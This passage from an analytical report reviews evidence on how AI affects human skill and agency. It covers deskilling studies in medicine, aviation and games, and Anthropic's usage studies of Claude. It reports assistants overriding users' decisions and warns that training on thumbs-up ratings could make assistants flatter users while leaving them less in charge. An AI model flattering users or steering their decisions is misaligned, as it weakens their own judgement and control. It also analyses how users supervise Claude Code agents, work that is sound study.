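The change in patients seems a more serious problem. People from a waiting list may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it, so the two differences roughly cancel out. The researchers could do less to account for the reason for the examination, because they did not know it for more than a third of the patients.

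On days when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier randomised trial, this device had raised detection by about a fifth, so if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate on AI days should have been about 34%. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection on days with and without AI, and a change in patients would have that effect.

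Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that the randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials also switched between working with and without it and may have become worse at working without it. If so, the trials compared AI with a weakened version of ordinary care. The Polish figures fit both explanations.

The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an unusually good period followed by an ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so any extra growths missed were probably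 mostly less dangerous ones.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes moved around the image less when they had help from AI. Doctors who are used to waiting for a marker on the screen may keep waiting for one when the software is off.

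Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can attend to something else, such as inspecting the folds where growths are hard to see. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and say that trials are now needed to determine whether the effect is real.

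Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that followed doctors after the AI had gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so only the changes are comparable with the Polish ones:

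| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using AI.

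There are two other ways to reconcile the studies. The experienced Norwegian doctors may have paid too little attention to the AI to become dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian count also leaves out the smallest polyps, which AI mostly helps doctors find and which a less attentive doctor would probably miss first.

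The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were no better at the end than at the beginning, despite about 17 more months of practice. AI may have kept them from learning (never-skilling), or they may have reached a normal plateau, since an earlier study by Schult and colleagues found that trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 examinations. The trial can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of beginners working without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors trained without it, but the study included only six people.

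A Japanese study weakens the case for a temporary effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, during which half of its examination rooms had the software. The 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked both with and without AI throughout, much like the Polish doctors. Their detection rates without AI did not decline. Those who started with high rates continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so the study can't rule out that they would have improved more without AI.

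The Japanese data show no sign that AI frees doctors to concentrate on more important things, which is the benefit van de Sande and colleagues hope for. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors found significantly more cancers in the examinations without AI. They suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, at 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, so AI would have made little difference to whether a doctor saw them. A difference between the two groups of patients is a more likely explanation.

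*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results, a large and lasting loss of skill at finding polyps looks unlikely. It is still quite possible that doctors pay less attention on days without AI, which would matter to the patients they examine then.

Some doctors think that losing a skill might not matter for long. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is a good reason not to defend every old skill, but in the years in between, complications still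 required open surgery and fewer surgeons were good at it.

### A year with an AI that plans radiotherapy

Detection rates don't measure how a doctor was thinking, only whether they missed something. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with cancer specialists at a five-site North American hospital system that had begun using an AI system to draft radiotherapy plans. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill the tumour while sparing the surrounding organs, and there may be several good ways to do this.

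The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who design the treatment plans in detail. The researchers interviewed 24 people, ran five workshops and held 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. By the hospital's own measures, planning was 15% faster with the system and the plans were slightly better.

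After a few months, some participants began to feel uneasy. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He said he used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now this happened less often. A physicist said that all the AI's suggestions were starting to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. By the ninth month, at least three of the dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

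Most of this evidence is self-reported. The clearest change the researchers observed directly was that people worked less thoroughly. One dosimetrist, who would normally have made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. This gave her less practice, which is how a loss of skill would begin, but her plans were still of acceptable quality.

In the nearest thing to a withdrawal test, an informal workshop exercise, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong because they report no timings from before the AI arrived and no comparison with similar staff who never had it. People who have spent months discussing their fear of losing a skill may also be quick to notice signs of it. The study is much better evidence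 that skilled people can feel themselves losing skill while every official measure improves.

The study also covers agency, which the colonoscopy studies did not measure. One participant admitted accepting suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them. A physicist sometimes doubted himself when he disagreed with it. Experienced staff still overruled the AI in unusual cases, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex ones. If this pattern holds generally, the people best able to supervise the AI are those who learned to plan before it was introduced.

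Some staff found their own ways to practise. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another started a weekly bet in which everyone predicted the AI's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. These habits were informal. When a physicist argued for official practice time, an administrator replied that it would be hard to win support for it while they were working 15% faster.

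### The argument from 1983

No one has used current AI for decades, so evidence on long-term effects has to come from older automation such as autopilots, industrial control systems and satellite navigation. These systems don't write or reason, so AI may affect its users differently, but their users' experience does show which kinds of skill survive years of disuse.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at the two jobs it leaves them, watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Her short paper was mainly about people who ran chemical plants and other industrial processes. Engineers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they can't automate everything, so they still need the operator for those two jobs.

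Watching an automated process is difficult because people cannot pay close attention to something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. Taking over is also difficult. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, which people normally learn by controlling it. And operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

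She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Four decades later, van de Sande and colleagues recommended essentially the same thing for colonoscopy.

Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of operators can hide the problem. Those of her day had learned by running plants manually, so the automated plants relied on skills that later operators would not have. The same may be true of the radiotherapy staff.

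She explains why a loss is likely but not how large it will be. Some evidence of a loss comes from office work. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo about a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Pilots

The most relevant evidence comes from aviation. For decades, autopilots have flown airliners for most of each flight, and pilots regularly train in simulators where researchers can switch the automation off.

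For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over. Without a map display, they were more likely to lose track of their position or misjudge which navigation step came next, and they had difficulty recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

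The study tested only sixteen pilots, and did not test them before their years of automated flying. But the difference between the two kinds of skill matters for AI. Hand-flying is like riding a bicycle, which people rarely forget. Keeping track of a changing situation is closer to what a lawyer, programmer or doctor does, and chatbots take over this kind of work.

Manual skill can also fade if practice becomes rare enough. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a precise landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than how long ago someone had trained. The study is only partial evidence that automation weakens pilots' manual skills, which is what Budzyń and colleagues cite it for. Long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings a month, so they would get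 less practice even without an autopilot.

The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 illustrates Bainbridge's problem. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do. They pulled the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

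Yet flying became much safer over the decades in which cockpits became automated. Automation can weaken a pilot's unassisted performance and still save lives, as long as it rarely fails. Regulators also require pilots to return to the simulator and pass tests throughout their careers to maintain their skills. Very few professions now adopting AI have anything similar.

### Drivers

Satellite navigation is a purer case of cognitive offloading, because hardly anyone practises without it on purpose. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested how well 50 regular drivers found their own way in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory.

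People with a poor sense of direction might rely on GPS more. To check this, Dahmani and Bohbot tested 13 of the drivers again three years later. Scores had fallen most among those who had used GPS most in the meantime, and these heavy users had not thought their sense of direction was poor at the start. This is a better design than a single survey, but 13 people is a very small sample, and something else, such as a move to an unfamiliar city, could have both increased their GPS use and affected their scores.

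Shorter experiments show more clearly that people learn less about a place when a device guides them through it. Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk six routes with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after being shown the way. Afterwards, the GPS users judged directions less accurately and drew less accurate maps than the people who had been shown the way. This is never-skilling, because the GPS users never had to work out the routes themselves.

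Most drivers would probably accept this trade, and it seems reasonable. A person who can't find their way without a phone depends on it, but the consequence is usually just being late, and they still choose the destination. The trade looks worse when the device starts to influence where people want to go, or when mistakes are serious and hard to notice.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players have faced stronger machines than any pilot or driver, and their play has improved. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one in 2016. The players' improvement suggests that contact with superior AI is not enough by itself to erode skill.

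*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied chess computers, an earlier and much weaker generation of machines. Home models went on sale in the late 1970s and reached players in Western countries long before they reached most players in the Soviet bloc, which gave the researchers something like a staggered rollout to study. Access to the computers improved people's play, mainly by giving them an opponent when good human ones were scarce.

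Chess computers were an imperfect substitute for human opponents. They did not make typical human mistakes, so people who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes. The comparison is also limited because the two halves of Europe differed in many other ways, including how much their governments spent on chess. But tournament results are an unusually good measure of skill, because players earn them without help.

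*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to assess 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play had hardly changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and the quality of those moves improved.

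Like the Polish study, this one compares professionals before and after AI, with no group who never encountered it. But it is far more convincing, because it has more than sixty years of data from before AI instead of three months. A sudden improvement after such a long plateau is hard to explain by a change in who was playing.

Some of the gain may come from memorisation. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues analysed 749,190 professional moves from the years before and after the public release of a strong Go program. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes after the release, and they improved most in the opening, which is the part of the game they can most easily prepare with a program and then repeat. Younger players gained more than older ones, and so did players in countries with more exposure to AI. Even if much of the improvement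 is memorised, players keep it when they play without the computer.

### Why the players improved

The rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, and organisers search for phones and ban cheats. A player who lets the computer do all the thinking at home will therefore lose in competition. The radiotherapy staff and most office workers face no such test of their unaided skill.

The programs also give players immediate feedback. A player chooses a move, then sees how much worse it was than the best move and what would have been better. The colonoscopy software works in the opposite order, pointing to a growth before the doctor has had to find it. It also can't alert the doctor to a growth that both of them missed. The coffee bet at the hospital probably helped because it made people commit to a prediction before seeing the machine's answer, as players do.

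Finally, players want the skill itself. Nobody pays a chess player just for good moves, since anyone with a phone can get better ones for free. A hospital wants safe treatment plans and an airline wants safe landings, and both would accept a machine that supplied them without any human skill. An employer can copy the tests and feedback fairly easily, by scheduling sessions without AI or asking for a judgement before showing the AI's. Making people care about a skill that their work no longer seems to need is much harder.

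Some players lose the motivation to compete. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, explaining that even if he became the top human player, he would not be the best, because nobody could defeat AI.

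## Usage records and surveys on what people hand over to AI

Researchers have to infer agency from surveys and from records of what people ask AI to do, because no test measures it as exactly as tournaments measure Go players' unaided skill.

### Why agency is harder to measure than skill

Handing work over to AI can be a sensible choice, so it is not in itself a sign of lost agency. Two requests for a chatbot to write a difficult message to a relative may look identical in usage records, even if one person has decided what to say and wants help with the wording, while the other has no idea what to say and sends whatever the chatbot produces.

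Satisfaction surveys can miss harm to people's agency. Someone who gets AI advice on every quarrel for a year may be happy with all of it and still find that they no longer trust their own judgement.

People also make choices under market pressure. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. The freelancers used AI to plan their own learning, and no employer told them what to learn. But the market left them little choice, and they increasingly aimed for skills they could sell immediately and gave up on longer-term development.

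In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By this standard, someone with GPS would not be disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, but a radiotherapy planner who could no longer tell a good plan from a bad one would be.

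### How much involvement workers want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) introduced a five-level Human Agency Scale that describes how much a task needs a person.

| Level | How the task gets done |
|---|---|
| H1 | AI does it alone |
| H2 | AI needs a little human input to do it best |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
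| H4 | AI needs human input to complete it |
| H5 | AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated how much human involvement tasks from their own jobs should have, and 52 AI experts rated the same 844 tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9% and a lower level on the remaining quarter. Equal partnership between human and AI was the workers' most common choice in 47 occupations. In 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, the experts' most common rating was H1, the level at which AI does the task without human involvement.

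Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally want more agency than the technology requires. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about need. Someone who chose H4 may have wanted control, or may just have thought AI was bad at the task. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, because when participants described how they would use AI, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings, and the most common reason was that they didn't trust it to be accurate or reliable.

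Workers in the survey also rated how much they would want AI to do a task for them if it could do all of it. On average they leaned towards automation for 46% of tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17%.

The scale measures how involved a person is in a task but doesn't record who chose that level of involvement, so even a perfectly accurate version wouldn't measure agency. A sales manager who delegates the monthly forecast to AI but decides what it is for would be near H1 and still in charge. A worker who corrects AI drafts all day, at a pace the employer sets, would be at H4 or H5 but have very little say.

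The experts' ratings reflect the AI agents of early 2025, when METR's time horizon was about an hour, so experts would probably put many tasks at a lower level now. The workers' wish to stay involved may not have changed as quickly.

### Whether assistants leave decisions to their users

An assistant's behaviour is easier to test than a person's agency. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support a user's control. For each behaviour, they sent every model 500 messages from simulated users.

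| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asks for missing information before answering | 24.2% |
| Respects the user's values, even unusual ones | 42.1% |
| Corrects a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helps the user learn without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Declines to act as a partner, friend or personal adviser | 33.0% |

Another language model graded the answers. Each answer started with 10 points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a student wanted to understand why a statistic called adjusted R-squared fell as they added variables, and asked for guidance "without directly explaining it". Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked questions, suggested a small experiment and kept all 10 points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer, which lost it 7 points. It lost 11 more for related faults, such as asking no guiding questions, so it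 scored zero.

That low score seems fair, because the student had said what kind of help they wanted. The tests on important decisions are more debatable. The simulated user asks the model to make a decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The model scores well if it declines. Declining is good when the user is panicking, but someone who has thought about the question for months and wants a tie-breaker has also chosen the help they want, and declining overrides that choice. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

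People don't agree much about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, each person's ratings agreed with the average of the others' at only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grading model scored 0.58, so it matched average opinion fairly well.

Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on asking for missing information, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. But on declining close relationships with users, Anthropic's models fell from about 90% in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the Claude 4 generation. All these models are now more than a year old, and each test was a single message, although reliance on AI usually builds up over many conversations. Still, the results show that newer models can be more capable but worse at supporting users'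 control.

### What people hand over in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. A small model first filtered out those with nothing relevant, such as purely technical requests. A larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks:

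- The user may come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that the government is plotting against them.
- The user may adopt Claude's moral judgements, for example about whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user may let Claude make personal decisions or write the messages that carry them out.

The grades describe what could happen, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

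The risk also varied widely by subject. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to someone they were dating and seemed to send its words unchanged.

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, someone seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. In about 1 in 2,100, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice.

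Sharma and colleagues also found about 3,850 conversations, or roughly 1 in 400, in which people depended on Claude at least moderately, for example by having trouble functioning without it. In roughly a quarter of these conversations, the person seemed to have no other support left. The records don't show whether these people turned to AI because they were isolated or became isolated through using it.

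These rates are rough. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's grade, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader who called every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones.

The trend over time is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Part of the rise came from people discussing riskier subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

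The people who leave ratings may have changed too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky, and 400 of the others are complaints about simple failures. If better models prevent those failures, the risky share rises from 5% to about 8% without anyone using AI differently. Individual users may also have come to trust Claude more and confide in it more. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which happened, because they didn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

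Users gave a thumbs up to risky conversations more often than to the average conversation, but they were much less positive when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Approval at the time is therefore a poor guide to whether help serves someone's own goals. This matters for the claim that people and AI improve together, because developers use such ratings in training. Relying on the ratings too heavily could make assistants more pleasing while leaving people less in charge.

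### What changes with experience

If people learn to direct AI by using it, experienced users should behave differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the two groups in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

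New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble, as a manager might with a new employee who has proved reliable. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less enthusiastic, writing in its headline that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

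Judging how well these people supervise would require knowing what share of the agent's mistakes they catch. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of a new user's 100 turns, and the user stops 5 of them. With more experience, the user attempts harder work, and the agent makes 30 mistakes in 100 turns, of which the user stops 9. Interruptions have almost doubled, but the share of mistakes caught has fallen from half to less than a third. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the increase in interruptions. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

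It is also unclear whether individual users changed their habits, because the average would rise if cautious users left at a higher rate than bold ones. Suppose 80 of 100 new users are cautious and approve everything automatically in 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 are bold and do so in 60%. The average is 20%. If only 8 cautious and 12 bold users remain after 750 sessions, the average is 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic can link a person's sessions in Claude Code, so it could compare each user's early sessions with their later ones, but its published figures group users by experience instead.

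Among Anthropic's own staff, a more stable group, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. They may have learned to give better instructions, but the models also improved during those months.

Experienced users seem to delegate less in ordinary chats. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) uses conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users more often worked through a task with Claude in several rounds, and less often handed over the whole task with a single instruction. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after also adjusting for model,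 purpose and country.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Claude Code. A programmer can let an agent take fifty steps unchecked and then run the program to see if it works, but there is no equivalent test for a cover letter. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise and that people may give up step-by-step checking more slowly in other fields.

The adjustments make it unlikely that longer-term users succeed just because they choose easier tasks. But as Anthropic acknowledges, early adopters may have been better at using AI from the start, or people who kept failing may have given up before February.

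These records fit somewhat better with the idea that people learn to direct AI than with the idea that they grow complacent, since we would expect complacent users to interrupt less and accept the first answer more often. But success rates measure how well people do with AI's help, so they can't show whether their own skills are growing or shrinking.

Anthropic was studying its own product in all of this research. *Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic when they wrote it. The company has data that outsiders lack, and it has published some unflattering results, such as the rise in risky conversations. However, Claude judged whether its own conversations had succeeded, and outside researchers can't read them to check. Anthropic also concludes from its Claude Code data that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and it has a commercial interest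 in that conclusion because it sells agents. It may well be right, since people who have to click "approve" hundreds of times a day will probably stop reading what they approve. Regulators should still want independent evidence before accepting the conclusion. Anthropic took a first step this year with a pilot that let three outside groups design their own studies of aggregate usage data.

### What people report about themselves

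Usage records show what people do with AI but not what they are thinking. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. People with more confidence in the AI were less likely to report thinking critically about the task, while those with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to. Many also said that their effort had shifted from doing the work to checking and adapting the AI's output.

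Trust in AI may make people careless, but people may also trust it most on routine tasks where it has rarely failed. In that case, checking less would be a reasonable use of their time. The survey can't separate these explanations because each person took it only once and it didn't vary how much they trusted the AI.

It also measured whether people thought they had been thinking critically and how much effort this seemed to take compared with working without AI. Effort is a poor measure of skill. An experienced accountant spots an error with less effort than a trainee, and in the writing experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who practised with AI made less effort and improved more. Someone may also work hard to check an answer and still miss the mistake.

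People's opinions of their own learning are not very reliable. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Of these users, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Users who most often handed over whole tasks were about as likely as others to say they were learning more.

These favorable self-assessments may be inaccurate. Turkish students who used the guided tutor also thought it had improved their exam results, and it hadn't. Anthropic says that its data don't rule out an erosion of skill. The sample was also unusual. Only 12% were women, about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, and people who had stopped using Claude were missing because they had no sessions to include.

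Doctors and nurses are more worried. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses said they were concerned about deskilling. Lenharo cites these figures alongside the Polish colonoscopy study and suggests that the fear might be justified. It might be, but the survey adds no evidence that skills are declining. Among patients, who have no clinical skills to lose, 68% were also concerned about deskilling. Respondents were probably thinking about the medical profession in general, and many may have been repeating what they had read.

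The wording of the question also matters. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* describes another survey, in which 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills to AI and 70% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about skill loss among medical students and trainees. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) defines deskilling as a growing overreliance on AI that reduces clinicians' skills and their ability to spot bad recommendations. A doctor could worry about overreliance without believing that anyone has lost a skill yet. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical information tools, so it has a commercial interest in how clinicians think about the risks of AI.

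Fear of deskilling may be strongest among people who have had the least time to build skills. Wolters Kluwer's *AI survey insights* (2026), which covers an earlier survey, reports that the concern stood out among clinicians with less than five years' experience. Some may be worried about never building skills in the first place ("never-skilling"), although the survey used the word "deskilling".

To find out whether fear grows with use, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, and none of these surveys reports doing so. Wolters Kluwer comes closest because it surveys doctors every year, but it doesn't say whether the same doctors answered in 2025 and 2026. Between those two surveys, the share of doctors using AI at work at least once a week rose from 38% to 74%, and only 9% said in 2026 that they never use it at work. Researchers who want to question doctors before they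 start using AI therefore have little time left.

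## Employment records on whether beginners still get the work that trains experts

The young clinicians who worry that they will never build their skills at least have jobs where they can practise. In other professions, firms may stop hiring beginners because AI can do their work. Payroll records and online CVs show how much this has happened.

### How routine work pays for training

Beginners in law, finance or programming take up a lot of their seniors' time. They repay it by doing routine work, such as reviewing documents or fixing simple bugs, and they also learn from that work. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) is a theory of when this kind of apprenticeship is viable. Invented figures for one trainee show how AI could end it:

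1. Before AI, the trainee's routine work is worth $70,000 a year to the firm. The trainee earns $50,000 and takes up $20,000 of seniors' time, so the firm breaks even.
2. An AI tool then does the same routine work for $30,000. The trainee's work is now worth no more than that, and the firm would lose $40,000 a year by training them on the old terms.
3. The firm would break even again if the trainee accepted $10,000 a year in return for becoming an expert later. Few people can live on that, and banks rarely lend against skills that someone has yet to learn.
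4. The firm could instead accept the loss and recover it later by underpaying the new expert. But a rival that has trained nobody could then offer the expert full pay.

The firm may therefore stop hiring beginners even if training them would be worth more than it costs. AI can also have the opposite effect. If it makes experts much more productive, becoming one is worth more, so trainees may accept lower pay or a longer apprenticeship.

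A firm can stop hiring trainees abruptly even if the tool gets cheaper slowly. If trainees need at least $40,000 a year to live on, the firm keeps hiring them until the tool costs less than $60,000.

### Why the loss is hard to see

A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately and still has all its experts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that these experts hide the problem because they trained before the technology arrived, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. The firm notices only when the experts retire, perhaps 15 years later. By then it may be unable to hire replacements from its competitors because they stopped training people too.

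Gradual adoption makes a decline in training easier to miss. A firm can go from ten trainees to nine, then to eight the next year, without ever deciding to stop training people, and its output may rise throughout.

This convincingly explains why a shortage would go unnoticed, but it doesn't establish that there will be one. AI might reduce the number of experts a firm needs, or people might find other ways to learn.

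Catrinescu's model of a firm with junior and senior staff, revised in October 2026, puts numbers on the delay. Juniors do the work that AI covers well, and seniors do the rest. A junior becomes a senior only through practice without AI, and this practice counts for less as AI covers more of the firm's work. The model measures training by multiplying three numbers, each relative to 2022: how many juniors the firm has, how much of their work they do without AI, and how much of the firm's work AI doesn't cover. In the main scenario for 2035, this gives

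0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87 = 0.36

Training has fallen by almost two-thirds, although the firm has only 4% fewer juniors. A junior of average skill would need nine years of unaided practice to reach senior level, up from about five in 2022. Yet the firm has lost only 1.5% of its output, because it doesn't run short of seniors until 2032.

The number of juniors is a poor guide to training in this model. It falls by 19% until 2027, then starts to recover as AI lets juniors take over work that used to need a senior. Their share of the staff rises from 58% in 2022 to 66% in 2035, but they use AI for much of the work they take over. Catrinescu says the most important measure here is how much juniors practise without AI on work the tool doesn't cover, and that companies don't record it. Companies also don't track how much time seniors spend on such work, or how long it would take to train a new expert.

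The dates are illustrative, because Catrinescu had to assume how fast AI covers new work, and the 2027 low point follows from an assumed adoption curve. The model also implies that firms should need 17% to 31% fewer seniors by mid-2026, but employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs has held up. Like Caosun and Aral's model, it leaves out what workers learn while using AI. Catrinescu accepts that someone who works with AI and is responsible for its mistakes may learn a lot.

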